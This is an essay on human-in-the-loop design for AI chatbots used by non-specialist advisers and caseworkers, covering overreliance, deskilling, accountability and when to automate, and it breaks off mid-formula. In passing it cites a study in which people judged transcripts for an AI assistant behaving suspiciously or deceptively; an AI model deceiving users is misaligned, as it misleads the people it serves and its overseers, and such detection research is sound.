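# Human-in-the-loop design for AI decision-support tools used by non-specialist staff

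## The tools, the staff who use them and the three design rules

A decision-support tool is software that offers a suggestion, draft or warning to a person who then makes the decision. Many recent ones are chatbots that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The staff who use them are often not experts in the subject. SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) describes Caddy, a tool at Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with benefits, debt and housing. An adviser types in a question and Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources such as the government's website. In Los Angeles, the company Nava built a chatbot for caseworkers at nonprofit organisations. Government Executive (2026) reported that Code for America, a civic-technology nonprofit, is developing a similar tool for caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition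 Assistance Program (SNAP, the US food-aid scheme once called food stamps). The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a model that drafts the letter a client receives after a call about debt.

Three design rules recur in guidance for such tools: the tool should explain its suggestions, ask the user to confirm before it saves or shares anything, and prompt the user to reflect. The rules are based on the view that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. Some people think the rules protect the public in practice, while others think they mostly move blame onto staff.

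### An invented case

In this invented example, an adviser at a local charity is helping a client who receives a fictional monthly benefit that depends on her income. The client has picked up extra shifts for only two months and wants to know whether she must tell the benefits office. The benefit's rules require claimants to report any rise in earnings within 30 days, even if it is temporary. The adviser, who spends most of his week on housing and debt, does not know this.

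He types the question into a chatbot. A few seconds later, an answer appears on his screen, with a draft note for the client's file below it that records what she asked and what he told her. He now has to decide what to say to the client, who is sitting across the desk, and what to save in the file, which the next adviser will read and probably believe. He could give her the right advice and still save a note that contains a mistake.

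The tool may correctly answer "Yes, report it within 30 days," or it may wrongly answer "No, temporary earnings do not count." Both answers are fluent and confident, and if the client acts on the wrong one, the office overpays her and later wants the money back. Real chatbots can vary in this way. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a SNAP client who receives a cash gift from a relative. Chatbots built on GPT models will generally answer, correctly, that the gift counts as income, but they can also answer that the client need not report it.

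### Two kinds of non-specialist

"Non-specialist" can mean that someone lacks expertise in the subject the tool advises on, or in AI. The adviser lacks both, but the gap in subject knowledge matters more for catching errors. Someone who understands AI knows that some of the chatbot's answers will be wrong, but not that this one is. To recognise the error, the adviser needs to know the reporting rule, or have the time and skill to find it and read it correctly. A colleague who knows the rule would spot the mistake even if she had no idea how a language model works.

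There are exceptions, such as when a language model invents a citation, as they sometimes do. Someone with training in AI would know to check that the source exists. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) names two sorts of people who usually oversee AI systems: experts in the field, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and people with training in how AI fails. It also cites an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over his own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. The adviser has the power to intervene, since he can tell the client something else, but he is short of knowledge.

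His position is common. The caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues studied help clients with a dozen or more programmes, which makes it very hard to become expert in each. The researchers gave 125 of them, with four years' experience on average, deliberately difficult questions about SNAP in California. Those without AI suggestions got 49% right, while guessing would have scored 20 to 25%. Only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material. Specialists get these things wrong too, as the question topics came from mistakes that government eligibility workers make, despite having more training and fewer programmes to learn.

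The same experiment does not prove that subject knowledge matters more, so that claim is based mainly on the reasoning above. Years of experience, familiarity with the material and frequency of chatbot use were each only weakly linked to accuracy. But so few participants knew the material well that the study was unlikely to show how much expertise helps.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

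A human is in the loop when a person must act before the tool's output takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, makes the same distinction: the system needs the person's participation in the first arrangement but not in the second. When a human is out of the loop, the system acts and no person takes part in the individual decision.

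The adviser is in the loop for both the advice and the file, because the client hears nothing until he speaks and the file does not change until he presses save. If the chatbot saved its notes automatically and the adviser could correct them later, he would be on the loop for the file but still in the loop for the advice. If the client typed her question into a public website and the answer went straight to her, the charity's advisers would be out of the loop. Each label therefore applies to a particular output, and a single product may need more than one.

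It also matters who the person in the loop is. According to Caddy's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, advisers see only answers that a supervisor has approved, and the design assumes experienced staff who can verify them. This means that someone with subject knowledge checks each answer, but the adviser has to wait for approval. Stanford Justice Innovation lists supervisors as a bottleneck in Caddy's use. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to explore this for experienced advisers. In the invented case there is no supervisor, so the person who needed help with the question also checks the answer.

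A person can be in the loop without checking the tool's output. An adviser who reads out whatever appears on his screen meets the definition, because the output takes effect only through him. Whether such approval counts as human involvement in law is a separate question.

### Four ways the case can end

The suggestion is right or wrong, and the adviser accepts or rejects it.

| | Adviser accepts | Adviser rejects |
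|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right ("Yes, report it within 30 days") | The client reports her extra pay and her payments stay correct. | Underreliance: the adviser trusts his hunch that short-term work does not count. The client reports nothing and ends up in debt. |
| Suggestion is wrong ("No, temporary earnings do not count") | Overreliance: the adviser passes the answer on. The client reports nothing and ends up in debt. | The adviser looks up the rule, finds the 30-day duty and tells the client to report. |

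Overreliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Either mistake leaves the client with a debt she did not expect, but the two need opposite remedies, because the adviser needed more doubt in the first case and less in the second. A feature that only makes him warier of the chatbot will push him towards rejecting its suggestions whether they are right or wrong (the right-hand column in both rows), so it will prevent some bad advice and cause some.

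Gosciak and colleagues found both errors in an experiment where they wrote the chatbot's suggestions in advance to control which were wrong. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without AI were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points, and a correct one raised it to 73%. Caseworkers also relied too little on correct suggestions. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly, although copying every suggestion would have scored 100%.

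Many cases of overreliance come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or miss what it leaves out, without enough checking. The table does not cover omissions. For example, the chatbot may correctly tell the adviser that the client must report her earnings, but not mention that the extra pay also affects her help with rent. The adviser then accepts a right answer and never discusses her help with rent. A single case of overreliance also does not prove automation bias, because the adviser may have looked up the rule, misread it, and agreed with the chatbot after an honest check.

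Researchers measure overreliance in different ways, which matters when comparing their results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for people who review court judgments, counts a case only where reviewers with the assistant followed a wrong recommendation and reviewers without it got the point right. This measure excludes an adviser who would have said "no" anyway, because the chatbot did not make his answer worse, though the plain definition includes him. The study found that reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost to overreliance.

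### What each rule is for

The rule to explain applies when the suggestion appears. The adviser would see the reason for the answer next to "No, temporary earnings do not count", ideally with a link to the passage it came from. Nava's chatbot does roughly this by setting out programme rules in plain language, with direct citations to sources that people vetted beforehand. The explanation is meant to reduce both errors by giving the adviser grounds to accept a right answer and reject a wrong one. How well this works depends on how much time and effort he needs to check the suggestion. A link to a forty-page manual may be of little use while a client is waiting.

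The rule to confirm applies later, after the adviser has made up his mind and before anything takes effect. The chatbot shows the draft note and stops until he approves it. This gives him a last chance to catch a mistake, and it makes clear that a person approved the note and who that person was. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, which drafts letters and emails from templates for prosecutors' offices in England and Wales, follows this pattern. A person reviews and finalises each draft, which then goes through further layers of approval. In the adviser's case, though, the confirmation step protects only the file. He may already have told the client the wrong thing, because he can repeat what is on the screen without confirming it first.

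A reflection prompt can come before or after the chatbot's answer appears. Beforehand, the chatbot might ask the adviser what he would tell the client if he had no tool. Afterwards, it might ask whether it matters that the extra work is temporary. Both prompts are meant to make him think about the case before he settles on the chatbot's answer, mainly to reduce overreliance. The prompts take time, even on questions where the suggestion was right and he would have accepted it.

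### Where the rules come from

Lazaros and colleagues trace the idea of keeping a human in the loop to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people need ways to observe a machine's behaviour and act on what they see. The decision-support systems built for business managers and military commanders in the 1960s and 1970s kept to this idea by leaving the decision to the person. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, later warned that poorly designed automation can make people perform worse, because they grow complacent, lose practice or get too many alerts. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, also notes that engineers had discussed keeping the human in the loop for years before the current interest in AI.

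By the 1990s, designers of intelligent software had begun to offer advice on addressing such worries. Donald Norman in 1994 and Kristina Höök in 2000 recommended safeguards such as verification steps, which are similar to today's confirmation step. In 1999, Eric Horvitz proposed that a program should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting on its guess against those of waiting for the user.

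Researchers at Microsoft later condensed two decades of this advice into 18 guidelines. For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) started with 168 candidates from companies, the press and academic papers. After narrowing the list, they asked 49 design practitioners to check 20 popular products, from music recommenders to navigation apps, against the guidelines. They found 313 places where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Guideline 11, "Make clear why the system did what it did", was among the most often broken. One participant complained that a navigation app always called its route the "best route" without giving the criteria.

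Of the three design rules, only the rule to explain is on the list, as Guideline 11. The entries closest to the other two are about letting users easily dismiss and correct the system's output, and having the system hold back or ask for clarification when it is uncertain about the user's goals. Much of the list aims to make things quick for users, whereas a confirmation step or a reflection prompt slows them down on purpose. The testing showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but did not measure whether products that follow them help users make better decisions. Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk or highly regulated areas may need specialised guidelines.

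Public bodies have since included much the same ideas in their own documents. Herrmann cites a European Commission expert group whose seven requirements for AI begin with human agency and oversight and also include transparency. SCVO describes Caddy as "built to support advisers, not replace them". *Design Principles for Human-Centred AI* (Cronholm and Göbel, 2022) attributes that position, in almost the same words, to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a test of language models by researchers working with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help caseworkers follow themes through a family's case notes, but could not correctly identify which notes bore on the family's goals, especially in complex cases. That task required a social worker's discretion, and the researchers likewise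 concluded that the models should serve as decision aids.

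## The argument that AI should support the person who decides

The three design rules take for granted that a person should make the decision. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The person knows things about the case that the tool does not.
2. The person can tell when the tool is wrong.
3. Someone must be answerable to the people whom the decision affects.
4. Making decisions keeps the person's skill alive.

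Therefore, AI should support the person who decides and not replace them.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that what the person adds is worth more than the time, money and mistakes that come with involving them. Otherwise, someone could accept all four premises and still prefer a tool that decides faster and more accurately. Knowing the case and spotting errors should improve today's decisions. Answerability would matter even if the person added no accuracy, and the person's skill matters for decisions they will make later.

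Each premise leans on one design rule more than the others:

| Premise | Main rule | What the rule does for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the case | Reflect | Gets him to think about facts the chatbot lacks, such as how long the extra shifts will last |
| Can spot errors | Explain | Gives him a reason or a source to check the answer against |
| Is answerable | Confirm | Puts his name to the note, while the explanation gives him a reason he can pass on to the client |
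| Keeps his skill | Reflect | Has him work out an answer himself, if the prompt comes before the suggestion |

The rules do the least for the adviser's skill, because a prompt that comes after the AI's suggestion gives the adviser practice in reviewing an answer but not in producing one.

### What the person knows about the case

In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) state the usual form of this premise, that clinicians can check or override a recommendation because they understand the context, have experience and know things about the particular patient. The adviser in the invented case has some of these advantages over the chatbot, which has only the question he typed. He can ask the client how long the shifts will last and see that she looks worried when he mentions rent.

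The adviser could type in the rest of the facts about his client, but he would need to know which ones matter, and that depends on rules he does not know. A benefits specialist would immediately ask whether the client also gets help with rent, while the adviser might hear her mention it and not realise that it is relevant. A tool that asked him about rent would solve the problem, but then the tool would be working out what is relevant and the adviser would only be supplying the facts.

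Needing the adviser as a source of information is different from needing him to decide, which weakens the premise. The best reply is that new facts keep coming up after the tool has given its answer. When the adviser tells the client to report her earnings, she may say that she already has, or that the shifts end next week. Someone in the room can then change the advice. The premise is therefore strongest for decisions made face to face, and weaker for those made entirely from a file, without talking to the client first.

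The Canadian child welfare study also supports the premise, because language models could not identify the case notes relevant to a family's goals. But social workers know their subject, so the study is weaker evidence for non-specialist staff.

### Whether the person can tell when the tool is wrong

A reviewer can make a tool's results worse as well as better. Suppose that a share *e* of the tool's suggestions are wrong. The adviser catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, but also rejects a share *r* of the right ones and gives a wrong answer instead. His review improves accuracy only if

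*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

Reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if they correct more wrong answers than they introduce by rejecting right ones. If the tool is right 70% of the time and reviewers reject 5% of its right answers, they have to catch about 12% of its wrong answers to break even. If the tool is right 90% of the time and they still reject 5% of its right answers, they have to catch 45%. So as tools improve, reviewers have to catch a larger share of the remaining errors to avoid making the results worse.

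Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected the relevant experiments up to mid-2023. They included only those that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. This gave them 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

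People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. Both can be true: someone whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% with a tool that is right 90% of the time has improved a lot and still fallen short of the tool. The second comparison varied with the kind of task and with who was better at it:

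| Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

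The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 effect sizes, but the gap between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. That gap matters for tools like the adviser's chatbot, which drafts a note (a creative task) and also answers a yes-or-no question (a decision), because the same person could improve the note and make the answer worse.

The last two rows matter most for non-specialists. One set of experiments in the collection used the same interface and the same pool of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust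 the AI. If so, the premise holds for people who are better at the task than the tool is, and many non-specialist staff are not.

The experiments behind these figures came before most of the language models that staff use today. They also varied enormously, and most used artificial tasks on researchers' own platforms. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are weak evidence about other ways to divide the work. There were also signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people, which may have inflated the 0.64. The last two rows are probably still a useful guide, though. If AI has overtaken people at more tasks since 2023, adding a person will make results worse on more tasks.

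Olawade and colleagues conclude the opposite about healthcare, that a clinician with AI does better than either alone. But their paper is a narrative review, which describes studies without pooling their results, and it left out studies of fully automated AI. Vaccaro and colleagues have better evidence on this point because every experiment they included also measured the AI alone. Clinicians could still be an exception, since many of the experiments used students or online workers, but the type of participant made no significant difference to the results.

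In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (May 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on questions about factual knowledge, long texts and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority vote of three to five online participants per question was correct 49.9% of the time. Using the participants' answer where the model seemed unsure raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The gain was small because participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

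The researchers also showed some participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and compared results on 122 questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Participants gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. They adopted its suggestion in 77% of cases when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not nearly enough.

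The 61% figure is easy to misread because the researchers chose questions that were unusually hard for the model. People working without the model correctly answered only 19.3% of the questions it got wrong, so most people who followed a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway. By the stricter measure of overreliance, which counts only answers that the tool made worse, the experiment found no harm on average. The experiment still counts against the premise, which depends on people correcting the tool when it is wrong, because they mostly did not.

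There are other reasons for caution. Only 46 people, none recruited as experts, saw the two suggested answers, and Xu and colleagues tested a single small model. The participants worked from the same questions as the model, so the experiment left out anything an adviser might learn directly from a client.

A defender of the premise can reply that the adviser does not need to know the answer if he can check it with little effort. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing people to the right part of a long text, but did harm when checking was tedious and people used the suggestion as a shortcut. This is a good argument for the rule to explain, provided the adviser can check the explanation in the time he has. It is less reassuring about what staff do today, since wrong suggestions made the caseworkers in Gosciak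 and colleagues' experiment less accurate.

### Who answers for the decision

A chatbot cannot lose its job, pay compensation or appear before a tribunal. If a client ends up in debt because of wrong advice, she needs someone who can tell her what happened, hear her side and correct the mistake. Keeping a person in the loop seems to guarantee that someone can do this.

Keeping a person in the loop may only guarantee that there is someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system at the person's expense.

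One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the critical tanks, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error." Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but someone else had designed the control room, and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks. She sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, and in the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car's systems, faced possible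 criminal charges.

The adviser has more control than the operators did. He can ring a colleague or tell the client that he will get back to her tomorrow. But he did not choose the chatbot, the sources it searches or the number of clients he sees in a day. If his manager expects him to see a client every fifteen minutes and checking an answer takes ten, his approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the answer, yet the charity can still blame him if it is wrong. The public policy scholar Ben Green has made a related criticism of government policies that rely on human oversight.

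One reply is that being answerable is different from being at fault. The adviser can explain the advice to the client and correct it, while the charity accepts responsibility for the tool and pays for its mistakes. The client would still have someone to answer for the advice, and the adviser would take much less of the blame for the tool's errors. This requires a policy, such as a written promise that staff will not be disciplined for following the tool after a reasonable check. A confirmation step alone is not enough, and may make things worse by recording an adviser's name next to every error.

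In the philosophy preprint *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional who uses the tool. It also matters whether the person affected can understand the decision, question it and change it. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career, but the point applies to the client here. An adviser who says "the computer says no" is in the loop but gives her no way to argue. She could check or dispute the answer if the adviser said "the rule is 30 days, even for temporary work, and here is the page".

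An organisation can also be answerable for a decision that no person made. A benefits office could publish the rules its software applies and employ staff who can overturn the results. So the premise shows that the client needs to be able to reach a person with the knowledge and authority to change the outcome, but not that this person must approve every decision beforehand. However, relying on complaints only works if the client knows that something is wrong. If a chatbot tells her that temporary earnings do not count, she has no reason to complain until the office asks for its money back.

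### Whether deciding keeps skill alive

Most of the evidence on skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still decides what to do about them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones,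 a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop may not reflect a loss of skill. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so anything else that changed between the periods could explain it. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those done with AI are included. Busier doctors might have missed more. Advanced adenomas are more worrying, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

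When *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that AI erodes clinicians' skills, this was the only study it identified. A Norwegian trial has since reported a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

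| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI was statistically significant. Their detection rate was higher at the end than at the start, but almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. That range is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. The two studies used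 different tools and counted different growths, so the comparison is imperfect. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet shown that it is common.

Even if the Polish result is right, it does not help the argument much. The doctors made every decision themselves, with and without the AI. If they lost skill anyway, a person can stay in charge of a decision and still get worse at making it. Doing some of the work without seeing the tool's suggestions would keep them in practice. In a letter about the study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and separately measure how well doctors do with and without it.

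They also question whether losing a skill is always bad. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps may spend more making sure the camera reaches every part of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is unavailable or misleading. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

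The adviser's problem is different, because he never learned the 30-day rule and may not learn it from the chatbot. The Norwegian result is discouraging, because the researchers expected the inexperienced doctors to stay better after the AI was gone but found no clear sign that they did. Spotting polyps is a visual skill, though, and an adviser who reads "report within 30 days, even for temporary work" may well remember it for the next client. No similar trial of benefits advisers settles the question.

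### The case for letting the tool decide

The best case for full automation is based on the client's interests. Suppose she has to wait three weeks for an appointment, which uses up most of her 30 days. A chatbot on the charity's website could have told her, on the day she started the extra shifts, to report her earnings. If the chatbot is right more often than the advisers are, requiring her to go through an adviser makes her wait longer for worse advice. Clients who never get an appointment would get no advice at all without the chatbot.

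Vaccaro and colleagues' results support leaving the person out where the AI is better than the person, since adding the person made performance worse by about half a standard deviation. Elish's work adds a different reason to do so. A person who can't improve the decision but will be blamed for it is better off out of the loop, and so is the public, which might otherwise believe that someone is checking.

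There are two good replies. The first concerns the cost of errors, which accuracy alone does not measure. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that it may be worth keeping people involved if they can prevent rare but very costly mistakes. Imagine a tool that recommends stopping people's benefits. Approving a wrong recommendation may leave a family without money for food, while rejecting a right one means that the office overpays for another month. If the first mistake is *k* times as bad as the second, a reviewer is worth having when

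*k* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of its right recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (*k* = 4.5), the reviewer needs to catch only 10% of the tool's errors to prevent as much harm as he causes. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, he needs to catch 45%. This can justify using a fairly poor reviewer, but not one who approves everything, because he catches no errors (*c* = 0).

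The other reply is that the charity may not know how accurate its chatbot is. To find out, someone who knows the rules has to mark a large sample of its answers, and those marks may be wrong once the rules change. The tool's own confidence is not a safe substitute. On the questions about suspicious behaviour that Xu and colleagues used, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a charity could not have used it to decide which answers to automate and which to send to staff.

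So automation is easiest to defend when the charity or office has measured the tool against the staff who would otherwise decide, when all the relevant facts are already on record, and when a mistake would do little harm and someone would notice it in time. Telling a client which form to use probably meets these conditions, but stopping her payments does not, even if the tool is more accurate on average, because she may go hungry before anyone reverses the decision. The question about temporary earnings falls in between, because the answer is simple but a wrong "no" stays hidden for months.

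### Replacing a task or replacing the decision

A charity can automate part of the adviser's work and still leave the decision to him. Elish cites a scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens with ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A tool can be at different levels for different tasks. In the invented case, the tasks are getting the facts from the client, finding the rule, applying it to her earnings, explaining the result and writing the note. The chatbot might find the rule and write the note on its own, while the adviser talks to the client and decides what to tell her.

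Dividing a task between the person and the AI in advance looks like a sensible compromise, since each could do what it does best. There is little evidence so far, as only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection did this. On average, the combinations did slightly better than the person or AI alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a large gain.

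Xu and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5-mini. The model broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and passed the ones it was unsure about to participants, then combined the answers into a final one. On hard factual questions that needed several look-ups, this raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. It also helped on long reading passages, but there participants received almost none of the smaller questions and the result only matched the score of the model alone. It did not help on the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

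The adviser could run into the same problem. The chatbot might find the 30-day rule, apply it correctly and write an accurate note, and he might check each step and find nothing wrong. But none of those steps includes asking whether the extra pay affects the client's help with rent. For the decision to remain his in more than name, he needs the time and knowledge to ask what the client's problem actually is, and the freedom to look beyond what the chatbot has given him to check.

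## How well non-specialist staff can spot a wrong suggestion

The best evidence on this question is an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues with 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles. The caseworkers were bad at spotting wrong suggestions but still did much better with a chatbot than without one. A tool that regularly misleads its users can still make them more accurate overall if it is right often enough.

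### The caseworker experiment

The researchers looked at federal audit data on the errors that SNAP offices made between 2017 and 2022, then had GPT-4 draft multiple-choice questions on the same topics. SNAP auditors from two states corrected the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The resulting benchmark has 770 questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, each with four or five options and one correct answer.

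A card beside each question described the client's age, gender, citizenship, work and disability status. One question asked whether the client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are 60 or over or legally disabled can do so.

Each caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group, which saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a suggestion, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written these suggestions in advance. For each question, the researchers and auditors picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, where the models had produced a wrong one, the most plausible wrong suggestion. This let the researchers set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of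 45) to 100%. They asked all the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average score | Caseworkers' average score | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot (control) | 31 | – | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% | 27 points |

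(The chatbot averages weight each accuracy level by the number of caseworkers who had it.)

All three groups of caseworkers with a chatbot scored higher than the control group but lower than their own chatbot. The top group's chatbot was 11 points more accurate than the middle group's, but its caseworkers were only 3 points more accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

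For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from a chatbot. On the easy questions in this set, caseworkers were right 75% of the time without a chatbot and 30% of the time after a wrong suggestion. This is a fall of about 60%, rather than the roughly two-thirds stated in the paper.

The size of the fall on easy questions is uncertain, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also decided which questions were easy after the experiment, based on how the control group did. Some questions may have seemed easy only because a few people in the control group guessed well, which would exaggerate the fall. Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on three questions that the researchers chose beforehand and showed to everyone, which are a fairer test. Caseworkers got 58% of these right without a suggestion, 82% with a correct one and 25% with a wrong one.

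Wrong suggestions were especially damaging when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as in the question about travel costs. The control group got 33% of these questions right, while caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got 7%. There were only four such questions, but the result counts against the argument that staff add value because they know the case. The caseworkers had the relevant facts on the card and still followed the chatbot. To spot the error, they also needed to know that age and disability mattered to the rule.

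Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether they accepted a suggestion depended mostly on how often they had accepted earlier ones. Those who believed their chatbot was accurate did score higher, but not necessarily because they judged it well. Even the worst chatbot was right slightly more often than the average caseworker working alone, so trusting it more usually helped.

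Caseworkers in the experiment could not look anything up, which was an important limitation because more than 60% of them use Google at least once a day at work. The suggestions also had no citations, unlike those from Nava's chatbot. In other ways the task was easier than real work, because nobody had to work out what to ask the chatbot and no client was waiting for an answer.

Inattention doesn't explain the results either. About 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are often distracted too. Participants who passed were misled just as badly. Their accuracy on the easy questions fell from 79% to 24% after a wrong suggestion.

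### When a tool does more good than harm

A tool helps if the gains from its right suggestions outweigh the losses from its wrong ones. Suppose it is right on a share p of questions. On those questions, staff answer correctly with probability h_c when they work alone and a_c when the tool assists them. On the questions that the tool gets wrong, the same two probabilities are h_w and a_w. Overall accuracy is then:

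- alone: p × h_c + (1 − p) × h_w
- with the tool: p × a_c + (1 − p) × a_w

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain:

gain = p(a_c − h_c) − (1 − p)(h_w − a_w)

The first term is what staff gain from right suggestions, and the second is what they lose to wrong ones. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even accuracy, which the tool has to exceed to be worth using:

break-even p = (h_w − a_w) ÷ [(a_c − h_c) + (h_w − a_w)]

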